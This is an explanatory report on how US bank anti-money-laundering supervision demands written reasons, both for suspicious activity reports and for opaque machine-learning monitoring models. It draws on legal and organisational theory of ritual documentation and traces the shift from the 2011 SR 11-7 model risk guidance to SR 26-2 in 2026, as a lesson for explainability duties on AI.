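# What bank anti-money-laundering supervision shows about requiring opaque AI systems to give reasons

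## What reasons must a bank give, and who reads them?

Anti-money-laundering (AML) supervision is the official examination of whether banks detect and report the movement of criminal money. In the United States it dates back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires financial institutions to keep certain records and file certain reports, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), part of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal bank supervisor. Large banks typically use software to screen their customers' payments first. Some of that software now uses machine-learning models, which can be opaque, meaning that users cannot tell from a model's workings why it gave a particular output. Banks must still give written reasons both for the customers they report and for the systems that flagged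 them. Proposals to regulate advanced AI often include a similar duty to explain, and the banks' experience gives some idea of what such a duty produces in practice.

Money laundering is handling money from crime in order to hide where it came from, who owns it or who controls it. A drug dealer with a bag of cash, for example, has to get it into a bank account and then move it around until it looks like income from an ordinary business.

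Banks file two main kinds of report on customer transactions. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a business day, whatever the cash is for. The suspicious activity report (SAR) calls for judgement, and the bank has to state in its narrative what looked wrong. The bank sends the SAR in confidence to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that writes the AML rules and receives both kinds of report.

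### From a payment to a report

Examiners, the officials who inspect a bank's controls and records, use a common manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the supervisors. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes how a payment can lead to a report. The process can start when a teller notices something odd or when the police make an inquiry. In a big bank, it usually starts with transaction monitoring, the automated screening of customers' payments for signs of crime. When a payment or a pattern of payments meets the system's conditions, the system produces an alert for a person to review.

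The reviewing analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. Banks have to understand their customer relationships and build and update risk profiles, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains, so there should be a record of what the account is for and what normally passes through it. Many alerts have ordinary explanations, and the FFIEC gives the examples of a house sale, an inheritance and a gift. The analyst records a conclusion and a recommendation, and a manager or committee then either files a SAR or closes the case, which is called a no-SAR decision.

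The federal rule on filing, which the government publishes online in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers transactions that come to at least $5,000, singly or together. The bank must report them if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does;
- the customer has arranged the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, such as the cash report;
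- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

"Has reason to suspect" also covers a bank that suspected nothing but had the facts in front of it. The bank must explain why the activity looks suspicious, but it does not have to establish that a crime took place. The FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement.

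No minimum applies to abuse by the bank's own insiders, and the threshold is $25,000 for some violations where the bank cannot name a suspect. All these figures may change. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a June letter to FinCEN that the agency's proposed reform of AML programmes did not change the filing thresholds. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the committee in September that his department was "actively working" on increases.

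The bank normally has 30 calendar days to file a report, counting from when it first detects facts that may justify one. It gets another 30 if it has no suspect and needs time to identify one. For something urgent, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The FFIEC interprets detection as the point when someone has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, rather than when the alert is raised. The review has no fixed time limit beyond a "reasonable period of time."

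### An invented case

In this invented example, the owner of a small flooring firm opened a bank account fourteen months ago and told the bank to expect card payments, about $3,000 a month in cash and no foreign transfers. Between March 2 and March 20, the owner makes nine cash deposits at four branches, never two on the same day. Each is between $8,900 and $9,700, and they total $83,700. On March 23, the owner wires $78,000 to a foreign company that the owner has never paid from this account.

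No currency transaction report is due, since no day's cash passes $10,000. A monitoring filter that looks only for days above $10,000 would miss all nine deposits, and the FFIEC warns banks about this gap. One alternative it mentions is a filter that adds up smaller cash transactions over a period, such as 15 days, and reports the customer when the total reaches a substantial sum, such as $30,000. Here that filter fires on the fourth deposit, when the running total goes from $27,600 to $37,300, which anyone with the account statement can check.

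The alert does not yet give the bank a reason to file. FinCEN (2025), in FAQs issued jointly with the banking agencies, confirmed that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank needs grounds to suspect that the customer arranged the transactions to avoid the cash report, a practice called structuring, which is itself illegal. FinCEN's definition depends on the customer's purpose and not on the source of the cash, so a customer can commit structuring with honestly earned money. The filter cannot detect purpose, so a corner shop that happens to deposit around $9,000 of takings every few days will trigger it just as the flooring firm did.

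A machine-learning score helps here. Suppose the bank runs a model that gives every customer a number between 0 and 1, and the flooring firm gets 0.94 while the corner shop gets 0.11. The analyst now knows which alert to open first. The model's inputs might include how far the cash exceeds the customer's profile, how many branches the customer used, how soon the money left again, and how all this compares with similar firms. The FFIEC calls systems that make such comparisons "intelligent," as opposed to rule-based. The model may also flag customers that no cash rule would catch, such as one who receives the same $83,700 in dozens of small transfers from strangers and then wires it abroad.

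But 0.94 is no use to an investigator. Someone has to write sentences, and in this case an analyst could write:

> Between March 2 and March 20 the customer made nine cash deposits totaling $83,700 at four branches. Each was between $8,900 and $9,700, and no two fell on the same day. The customer has a residential flooring business with expected cash of about $3,000 a month. On March 23 the customer wired $78,000 to a foreign company not previously paid from the account. When the bank asked about the source of the cash, the customer said "several jobs" and produced no invoices. The amounts and the spread across branches suggest an attempt to avoid currency transaction reports.

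These reasons are articulable, meaning specific enough for one person to write down and another to check. An investigator can ask the branches for their camera footage, look up the foreign company, or find out whether the firm laid any floors in March. A vaguer narrative might read: "Customer made multiple cash deposits below the reporting threshold. The activity is unusual and has no apparent lawful purpose." This echoes the wording of the rule and would fit many customers, including the corner shop.

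The good version gives the reader a lot of information about the customer but none about the model. The analyst never mentions the score, and would have written the same words if the score had been high for a different reason. Drafting advice also encourages this kind of narrative. Wipfli's *The Dynamics of a Well-Written Suspicious Activity Report Narrative*, a consultancy's guide, recommends "persuasive language" for the passage on why the activity is suspicious, and suggests writing for a skeptical audience. That is sensible if the aim is to get an investigator's attention, but it makes the narrative an argument for a conclusion the bank has already reached.

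The analyst might reasonably have closed the case if the owner had produced invoices for three large jobs paid in cash and a contract for imported timber that matched the wire. The closure note could be a line or two, and in October 2025 the US agencies clarified that they do not expect banks to write one at all.

If the analyst concludes on March 30 that the activity is suspicious, the bank has until April 29 to file, 37 days after the money went abroad. The reporting rule would not have stopped the wire. A SAR gives investigators information, and blocking a payment or closing an account is a separate decision.

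### Why a learned model can be opaque where a rule is not

A person wrote the cash filter, which consists of a dollar amount and a number of days. Anyone who reads it can predict how it will treat the next customer, work out which customers it will miss, and argue that the $30,000 threshold is too high.

Nobody writes the conditions of a learned model in this way. Its developers might collect several years of past alerts, each marked with whether the bank ended up filing a report, and run a procedure that adjusts the large set of numbers making up the model until its scores roughly match the marks. An engineer can print out all of these numbers and still be unable to say why the flooring firm got 0.94, because no single number stands for "used too many branches." A fourth branch might raise one customer's score sharply and barely move another's, depending on the age of the account, the type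 of business and many other inputs. The scores can also depend on something nobody intended. If the bank's analysts used to file more readily on customers from one district, a model fitted to their decisions may score customers partly by district, and no line of its code will show this.

The difference is one of degree. A model with five inputs and a simple formula is easy to understand. A rule-based system can contain many overlapping rules, some for every account and others only for certain groups, and its owners may struggle to explain how the whole system behaves. An engineer can still find out which rule fired, but a large learned model may have nothing comparable to find.

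Large banks are more likely than small ones to face this problem. The New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024) lists model complexity among the risks of using AI for AML. By then, some of the largest institutions had invested heavily in the technology or in exploring it. Most smaller ones had not, mainly because of the cost and because they did not know how much credit supervisors would give them for it.

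### Reasons for a case, for a model and for a programme

A bank gives its reasons in at least three sorts of document, written by different people for different readers. It can do well on one sort and badly on the others.

The bank's investigators write the SAR narrative, the form's only free-text space for summarising the suspicious activity. The FFIEC calls the narrative "critical" and says some banks submit ones so incomplete or disorganized that further analysis is difficult or impossible. The readers are FinCEN, law enforcement agencies from federal to local level, and the bank's examiners. A law enforcement investigator who finds a report useful can ask the bank for the records behind it, such as deposit slips, without a subpoena, and the bank must keep those records for five years. FinCEN also analyses reports in bulk. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 33,904 Bank Secrecy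 Act reports that linked about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to online investment scams, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Examiners read individual reports for another purpose. The FFIEC tells them that the decision to file is "an inherently subjective judgment," and that they should focus on the bank's decision process and generally not criticize its interpretation of the facts. If the bank followed its own procedures and decided not to file, examiners should accept the decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This is a reasonable way to treat judgement calls, but it means that examiners, who have power over the bank, mostly check whether reasons are present and complete, and seldom whether they are good. Closure notes have even fewer readers, since they normally stay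 inside the bank until an examiner samples them.

A bank's reasons for the design and settings of its monitoring model belong to model risk management, its practices for testing, documenting and limiting the use of quantitative models. The developers (or an outside vendor) and the managers who choose the settings write the design records. People independent of them test the system and write the validation records. The FFIEC expects management to document and be able to explain the filtering criteria and thresholds and why both suit the bank's risks. It also expects periodic testing, and independent validation that the system detects suspicious activity. The compliance officer, the validators and the examiners read these records and can demand changes. A validator who doubts a cut-off of 0.80 could have analysts review a sample of customers who scored just below it, as if the system had flagged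 them. An examiner can ask whether the bank set the cut-off to suit the number of analysts it employs, because the FFIEC says that staffing alone should not determine the volume of alerts.

The FFIEC's wording fits rules better than learned models. For the cash filter, the bank could explain in a paragraph that it chose 15 days and $30,000 because of how people who structure deposits tend to behave. For the model, the bank can explain the cut-off, the training data and the test results, but it cannot read the criteria directly from the model. Even a very good validation file shows only how the model performs across many customers, not why it gave the flooring firm 0.94.

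**The programme.** The main document is the risk assessment, in which the bank's compliance staff set out which customers, products and places expose it most to criminal money. A bank that served many cash businesses would be expected to say so and to assign analysts to them. Supervisors read the assessment, and their powers are strongest over the programme as a whole. The New York City Bar Association points out that federal supervisors must issue a cease-and-desist order for certain failures of a whole programme. Individuals can be penalised too. In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank.

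Pending reforms would give the programme even more weight. FinCEN and three of the banking agencies proposed new programme rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Banks would have to include FinCEN's national priorities, which range from corruption and fraud to human trafficking, in their risk assessments and direct resources to the higher risks. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervision and enforcement would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals on October 26, 2026. If the agencies adopt them, a poor narrative about one flooring firm will matter less to the bank's standing than it does now, unless the bank has written many poor narratives.

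### Why the customer cannot answer the report

The owner of the flooring firm reads none of this. Under the eCFR text, no bank or bank employee may disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR in a private lawsuit must refuse and notify FinCEN. The law also shields the bank from civil liability for making the report. By contrast, a person denied credit is entitled to a notice of the reasons.

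FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) gives three reasons for the secrecy. A suspect who learns of a report can move the money or destroy records, people who file reports may be in danger if their names get out, and disclosure would deter banks from reporting. The ban on disclosure covers the report but not the underlying facts. The bank may ask the owner where the cash came from, discuss the dates and amounts of the deposits, and even explain that it is closing the account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, provided it does not reveal that a SAR exists. The agencies accept that a customer who knows about the filing requirement may guess that the bank filed one.

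This gives the owner some chance to be heard, mainly before the bank files its report, but it helps much less afterwards. Suppose the owner sent the invoices and the analyst overlooked the email. FinCEN and any investigator who searches for the firm will then read in the narrative that the customer "produced no invoices," while the owner, the one person who could spot the mistake immediately, will never see it.

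## What are written reasons for, and how do they become ritual?

The owner of the flooring firm cannot correct the bank's report, because the law keeps it secret. Letting affected people object is one purpose of a duty to give reasons. Defenders of the duty usually name three more: writing reasons makes the decision-maker think, lets other people find errors, and leaves a record for anyone who later has to assign blame. These purposes depend on different readers, so the same duty can serve one purpose well and another hardly at all.

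Having to write reasons can make an official think, even if nobody reads them. The law professor Ashley Deeks (2020), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, says that better decisions are perhaps the greatest benefit of giving reasons. An official who must give reasons will probably deliberate longer, examine the choice more closely and ask experts for help. Judges sometimes say that a judgment "won't write," meaning that they reached a conclusion but couldn't find an argument for it that held up in writing.

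A reader has to know the subject and see the reasoning to find errors. An appeal court that has a trial judge's reasons can identify the step that went wrong, which is much harder with only the result. A person who wants to object needs the reasons too. In an English case reported in 1994, a dental institute had lost funding over a poor research rating and wanted to know why it had received that rating. Mr Justice Sedley, quoted in the New Law Journal, said that reasons can keep a decision-maker's mind on the right questions, show the recipient that someone dealt with the issues properly, and alert the recipient to a flaw worth taking to court. The court still held that the funding council did not have to explain, partly because academic judgement is hard to put into words.

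A record for assigning blame matters only if something goes wrong, but people who expect blame write with a possible inquiry in mind. In banking, this is defensive filing, which means reporting or documenting to avoid blame rather than to inform.

Secrecy weakens a duty to give reasons but doesn't make it pointless. Deeks studied national security decisions, where US officials often give their reasons only to other officials. She argues that, compared with giving no reasons, this practice improves decisions and constrains the people who make them, though less than giving public reasons would. SAR narratives are in a similar position.

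Most of these claims rest on argument rather than measurement. In *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, a paper on the reasons government agencies give, Stiglitz notes that few people have tested empirically whether public reasons do much, and that some legal scholars have long doubted that they do.

### Why a reason commits the person who gives it

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued more specifically in "Giving Reasons" (*Stanford Law Review*, 1995) that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it has in effect announced a rule. He repeats the claim with everyday examples in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). Someone who says "I'm carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain" implies that they carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe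 it to other patients with high cholesterol.

Someone who gives a reason therefore owes the same treatment to the next case that fits it. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend asks whether he will also give to another charity that does the same. Schauer can refuse, but he now needs a distinction, such as a difference between the charities or having run out of money. The commitment is presumptive, so a good enough contrary reason can defeat it.

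Schauer also gives an example of a court dropping the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down private agreements that barred house buyers by race. It reasoned that a private act of discrimination becomes an act of the state once a court enforces it. That reason would also cover a racist clause in a will, or a shop owner who asks the police to remove people because of their race. The Court did not apply the reason that broadly in later cases, which suggests to Schauer that the Court never took it very seriously.

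This gives a practical test of a bank's stated reasons. Suppose the bank reports a customer because cash deposits far exceeded what the business should produce. An examiner could list every customer whose deposits exceeded expectations by as much and check what the bank did about them. If it reported a handful and ignored hundreds, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The test is especially useful where a learned model selected the customers, because a narrative can be true of the reported customer and equally true of many the model did not select.

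But someone has to compare the reasons given in different cases. Courts publish their opinions, and the losing side in the next case has a strong incentive to search them for inconsistencies. Nobody outside the bank and the government can search suspicious activity reports (SARs) this way, and a reader who sees one narrative at a time will not notice if the bank ignored the same reason last week.

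Giving reasons also takes time. Schauer points out that trial judges rule on most objections with a single word, because trials would otherwise stall, and that juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts. Reasons can be highly valued in a legal system even if most of its decisions come without them.

### When expecting to justify a choice helps

Psychologists have tested part of this in laboratory experiments on "accountability", which means expecting to have to justify a judgement to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the large literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse.

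According to Lerner and Tetlock, people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable for it. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if they believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reached the judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views towards it instead, and if they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending their position.

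Philip Tetlock's experiment in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) shows why it matters when people learn that they must justify a judgment. Participants reviewed the evidence from a criminal case and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Everyone got the same evidence, but some saw the incriminating part first and others the favourable part. One group never expected to justify its verdict, another learned before seeing the evidence that it would have to, and a third learned this only afterwards.

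Among people who did not have to justify themselves, those who saw the incriminating evidence first were more likely to think the defendant guilty, although the order should have made no difference. The effect disappeared among those who knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves, but remained among those who found out only after seeing the evidence. Presumably the early evidence had already influenced how they interpreted the rest, and a later demand for reasons could not undo this.

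Laboratory participants' careers usually don't depend on their answers. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, recruited real account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about the copy for an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015), reviewing work on accountability in organisations, lists other experiments in which accountability led to more age stereotyping, wasted resources or flawed performance evaluations.

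A bank analyst's situation meets only some of these criteria. The analyst knows before opening the alert that a decision to report will require a narrative, and the readers are competent and entitled to ask. But the analyst writes the narrative after deciding to report, when the task is to support that conclusion, and may also have a good idea of what the readers want. If a missed criminal brings criticism and a needless report brings none, the experiments suggest that the analyst will lean towards filing and then write a competent defence of it. Nobody ran these experiments on bank staff, so this is an extrapolation, but Brown's result makes it more plausible than the student studies alone would.

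### How records drift away from the work

An analyst may write a poor reason out of haste or self-protection. A whole organisation can also come to produce records that have little to do with its decisions, without anyone intending to deceive. In this report, "ritual documentation" means records like these, which are made to show compliance and whose content would be much the same if the decisions were worse.

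The classic account is *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies, programmes and procedures) from the work its people actually do. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a proper organisation, whereas the usual theory was that organisations adopt them to coordinate work. An organisation without these structures looks negligent, even if it works well.

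One of their examples is close to model documentation. They observe that a company benefits from having economists produce econometric analyses even if nobody reads, understands or believes them. The analyses reassure investors and customers that the company's plans are sound, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

Organisations that adopt structures for show face a problem, because the official rules are general and the work is full of particular cases. An organisation that enforced its procedures strictly would get less done, and one that inspected itself closely would produce evidence that its procedures do not work. Meyer and Rowan say that organisations avoid this by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff do the work in whatever way is practical. Goals become vague, so that a hospital's stated aim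 is to treat patients rather than cure them. Managers avoid collecting data on results, and inspection continues only as a ceremony.

Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies often accept credentials and broad evaluations at face value, because looking closely takes effort and could unsettle an arrangement that suits everyone. Meyer and Rowan call this the "logic of confidence." It somewhat resembles US examiners' deference to a bank's reading of the facts, though that deference may be reasonable.

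Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations behave like this to different degrees, depending mainly on how easily outsiders can judge their output. Customers can inspect a car and complain if it is bad, but it is much harder to show that a school has failed to educate someone. AML work looks closer to the school, because nobody knows how much criminal money a bank failed to notice. The theory therefore predicts a good deal of ritual in AML, but Meyer and Rowan only illustrated their propositions with examples and left the testing to others.

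In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, which he traces to political demands for accountability. Audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. An auditor can count the stock in a warehouse, but cannot readily observe whether a thousand doctors are treating patients well. The auditor therefore checks the organisation's own controls instead of the work itself, asking whether the hospital has a system for monitoring quality, whether the right people signed the forms, and whether the files are complete.

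Power thinks audits can go wrong in two ways. The audit may become disconnected from the work, as in Meyer and Rowan's account, or it may take over the work, so that staff spend their time on what an auditor can trace. A bank analyst who spends ten minutes considering whether a customer is a criminal and fifty minutes on the file would be an example of the second. Power's book interprets a trend and does not measure how often audits fail. Power (2022) looked back at the thesis in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, which he called a self-critical essay.

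Bad audits may not discredit auditing if audits are also the main source of evidence about how well an organization is doing. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) call auditing the central tool in a "logically sealed system" of management. A bank with complete files and a clean examination has little way of finding out that its analysts are missing most of the laundering.

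Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who studied employment discrimination, explained how the law itself can adapt to the ritual. According to a summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. They created anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and other structures they could point to as evidence. Edelman calls such structures symbolic compliance when they signal obedience whether or not they improve anyone's treatment at work.

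*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more inclined to treat the existence of such symbolic structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the worker bringing the case had little power, or when the case turned on something a judge could not observe, such as a motive. Employers had thus helped to set the standard by which courts judged them. This is stronger evidence than Meyer and Rowan or Power provide, because it tracks a change across many decisions, but it covers only what judges accepted, not how much discrimination each employer's procedures prevented.

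Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) sets out the whole theory. In a review quoted on the publisher's page, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec names three things that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. She finds all three especially prominent in financial regulation. AML has them too: "reason to suspect" is vague, nobody can count undetected laundering, and banks rely on compliance officers, lawyers and consultants to tell them what examiners expect.

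### What a ritual can still do

A ritual can still have value. Meyer and Rowan say that the displays of good faith in a decoupled organisation are "in no way fraudulent." People who publicly commit themselves to a purpose often work informally to achieve it, and an organisation full of such people may do better in the long run than one that measures everything. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether the overall effect is good.

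Records can also be useful in ways their authors never considered. An analyst who files a formulaic narrative still has to include names, dates, amounts and account numbers. Years later, an investigator searching for one of those names may find the report and follow it up. The analyst's reasoning contributed nothing to this, but without a duty to write something down, there might have been no record to find.

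A rule that people follow only for show can also set a norm, which commits the organisation in Schauer's sense. If a bank's written policy requires analysts to examine the source of a customer's cash, a junior analyst can cite it to a manager who wants to approve a profitable client without this check. The manager can overrule the analyst, but would be going against the bank's stated policy and may have to do so in writing.

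These benefits are real, but they do not include understanding the system well enough to predict its decisions and to find and correct its errors. The investigator who finds a name in an old report does not learn why the bank's model selected that customer, or whom it missed. Writing files also takes hours that could go into investigation, and a supervisor who sees a complete file may conclude that no one needs to look further. If the aim is to preserve evidence, a structured form with the transaction data might do so with less work than a written narrative.

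### Four conditions for a useful reason

The four conditions below are this reference's own test for telling a useful reason from a ritual one. They draw on the arguments of these authors, none of whom provides a ready test. The examples are invented.

1. The reason tracks what produced the decision. A manager tells analysts to report every customer with a model score above 0.9. An analyst does so, and writes that the payments did not fit the customer's business. This may be true, but a reader who uses it to predict the bank's next report will often be wrong, because the analyst was going by the score.

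2. The reader can test the reason. An analyst closes an alert with a note that three monthly transfers were rent from tenants. A colleague who doubts this can ask for the leases. If the note had said "consistent with expected activity," the colleague would have had nothing to look up.

3. A bad reason has consequences for whoever gave it. An examiner notices that a bank closed forty alerts in a week with the same sentence, and makes the bank reopen them. An examiner who checked only that each file contained a sentence would have taught the bank to keep using it.

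4. Later results reach the decider. An analyst closes an alert because the customer says the money was an inheritance, and a year later a court convicts the customer of fraud. If nobody tells the analyst, the next customer with an inheritance story will sound just as convincing.

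## How have supervisors demanded reasons from models, and why has the US relaxed the demand?

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to meet something close to these four conditions, though for a model as a whole rather than for each of its decisions. Bankers usually call their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) "SR 11-7". In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with shorter guidance and asked for less.

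### What the 2011 guidance asked for

SR 11-7 covers models of all kinds, and most of its examples come from lending and trading. The agencies worried that a model could be wrong, or that people could use a sound model for a purpose it didn't suit. They therefore wanted validators who had not built the model and had no stake in the result. They divided validation into three parts.

The validators first assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. The developers should have evidence for their choices of theory, data and variables, as well as all their other choices, and should have compared alternatives. For the model that gave the flooring firm 0.94, the bank would have to explain why the number of branches is an input and why its analysts' past decisions are good training data. A validator who examined those decisions might discover that the analysts had filed too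 readily on customers from one district. The agencies also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and watching the output. If one fewer branch lowered the firm's score from 0.94 to 0.30, the validator would have reason to suspect that the model was unstable.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as customers and products change. It includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's output with that of another model or data source. The agencies also wanted banks to track how often staff ignored or reversed the model's output, since frequent overrides suggest the model needs rebuilding.

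Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. For example, a lender can take a thousand borrowers to whom its model gave a 5% chance of default and count how many default. If 120 do instead of about 50, something is wrong with the model, even if it is well documented.

The agencies called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. These people need the right incentives, enough technical knowledge and enough influence inside the bank. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested looking for cases where a validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. This is a good test of whether documentation has become a ritual, because a bank could produce hundreds of validation reports without changing anything.

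Finally, the bank had to write all this down in enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates," along with its limitations and main assumptions. The agencies accepted that people who know a model well may see little point in documenting it, and told banks to give developers incentives to do so.

SR 11-7 did not require banks to explain individual outputs. A bank could comply fully without knowing why the flooring firm scored 0.94 rather than 0.60. The agencies also recognized that vendors often keep their code secret, so a bank using a vendor's model might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Even in 2011, then, supervisors accepted tests of a model's behavior as a partial substitute for examining its inner workings. They did so because of trade secrets rather than complexity, but a bank that cannot make sense of its own model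 is in much the same position as one that cannot read a vendor's code.

### How the guidance reached money-laundering software

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A method that scores customers for suspicious activity fits this definition. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, by which point all three main federal bank supervisors used it.

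In 2018 FinCEN and the bank supervisors issued a joint statement on innovation in AML. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they encouraged banks to explore new approaches and described how they would deal with pilot projects. The accounting firm CLA's summary, *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on BSA/AML Innovation*, adds that the agencies mentioned artificial intelligence as a technology that could strengthen compliance. Banks could keep their existing methods, and those that tried new ones still had to meet their AML duties. For a bank testing a learned model, this probably meant running the old rules alongside it.

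The statement on innovation left open how much of SR 11-7 a bank had to apply to its monitoring software. The agencies addressed the industry's questions about this in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). They said that the guidance did not have the force of law, that each bank could decide which of its AML systems counted as models, and that a simple tool that flags transactions above a set value probably was not one. A bank could also make small changes to a model without validating all of it again, because it may need to respond quickly when criminals change their methods.

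But the agencies also wrote that "prudent risk management" of automated monitoring involves periodically testing the system's criteria and thresholds and independently validating its method and effectiveness. A bank's compliance officer would probably not read this as optional. Larson's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* advised banks to take "with a grain of salt" the agencies' assurance that they had created no new expectations. According to the copy on Mondaq, this is because the law requires a bank's AML systems to be reasonably designed, and a regulator could easily decide that an unvalidated system is not.

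In the 2021 statement, the agencies also acknowledged a problem with applying SR 11-7 to AML models, which may lack the outcomes that outcomes analysis requires. The lender in the earlier example finds out who defaulted, but a bank that files a SAR on the flooring firm may never find out whether the owner was laundering money. It is even less likely to find out about the customers it did not report. The bank can compare the model's scores with its analysts' filing decisions, but this only shows whether the model agrees with the analysts, and both could be wrong.

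When a bank cannot check a model's results, it has to justify the model more by its design and documentation, which are the hardest parts of the case to make for an opaque learned model. A bank can test an opaque credit model against a few years of repayments, but it cannot check an opaque AML model nearly as well.

The agencies seem to have been unsure how well the principles fitted. Along with the statement, they asked for comments by June 11, 2021, on how far the principles supported AML compliance (OCC, 2021).

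### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three bank supervisors issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaces both SR 11-7 and the 2021 AML statement. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws the agency's examiners' handbook on models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
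|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theory are excluded |
| Which banks | All banks under the two agencies, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
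| Soundness of the design | Documented evidence for all choices, including the theory | Theory may matter for some models; for others, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Possible if validation is not feasible, for instance for lack of data, with other controls | Possible in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with other controls |
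| Documentation | Enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate" |
| Status | Banks should make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations" | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |

The row on design matters most for opaque models. An interpretability measure is a technique for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. For example, it might show that the gap between the flooring firm's actual and expected cash added most to the model's output of 0.94. Under SR 26-2, a bank can offer this evidence in place of a theory of why the model works. The agencies set no standard for judging whether the estimates reflect what the model really did.

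Benchmarking gives a bank even less insight. If the old cash filter and the new model both flag the flooring firm, the bank has some reassurance that the model is working, but it still doesn't know why the model flagged the firm. In 2011 the agencies warned that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank false comfort. They left this warning out in 2026, although benchmarking now plays a larger role.

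They also cut the part on documentation from three paragraphs to two sentences, which mention continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and repairing faulty models. Banks that follow the section on validation still have to "assess and document" a model's design, so the files will not disappear, but they no longer have to make sense to an outsider. Under the 2011 standard, examiners could test a file by giving it to a competent person who had never seen the model and asking how the model works and where it fails. If a file failed that test today, an examiner could not point to any line in the guidance that the bank had not met.

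SR 26-2 still describes effective challenge, which requires challengers with expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed, and it still includes outcomes analysis. On paper, then, the agencies kept the criticism and the testing but reduced the written explanation. That could be sensible for a credit model, but it is less obviously so for an AML model, where testing against outcomes is weak.

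The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk from "adverse consequences" to "adverse financial consequences." When a monitoring model misses a fraudster, most of the financial harm falls on the victims rather than the bank. However, SR 26-2 treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, so a large bank that follows it would probably still examine its AML models closely.

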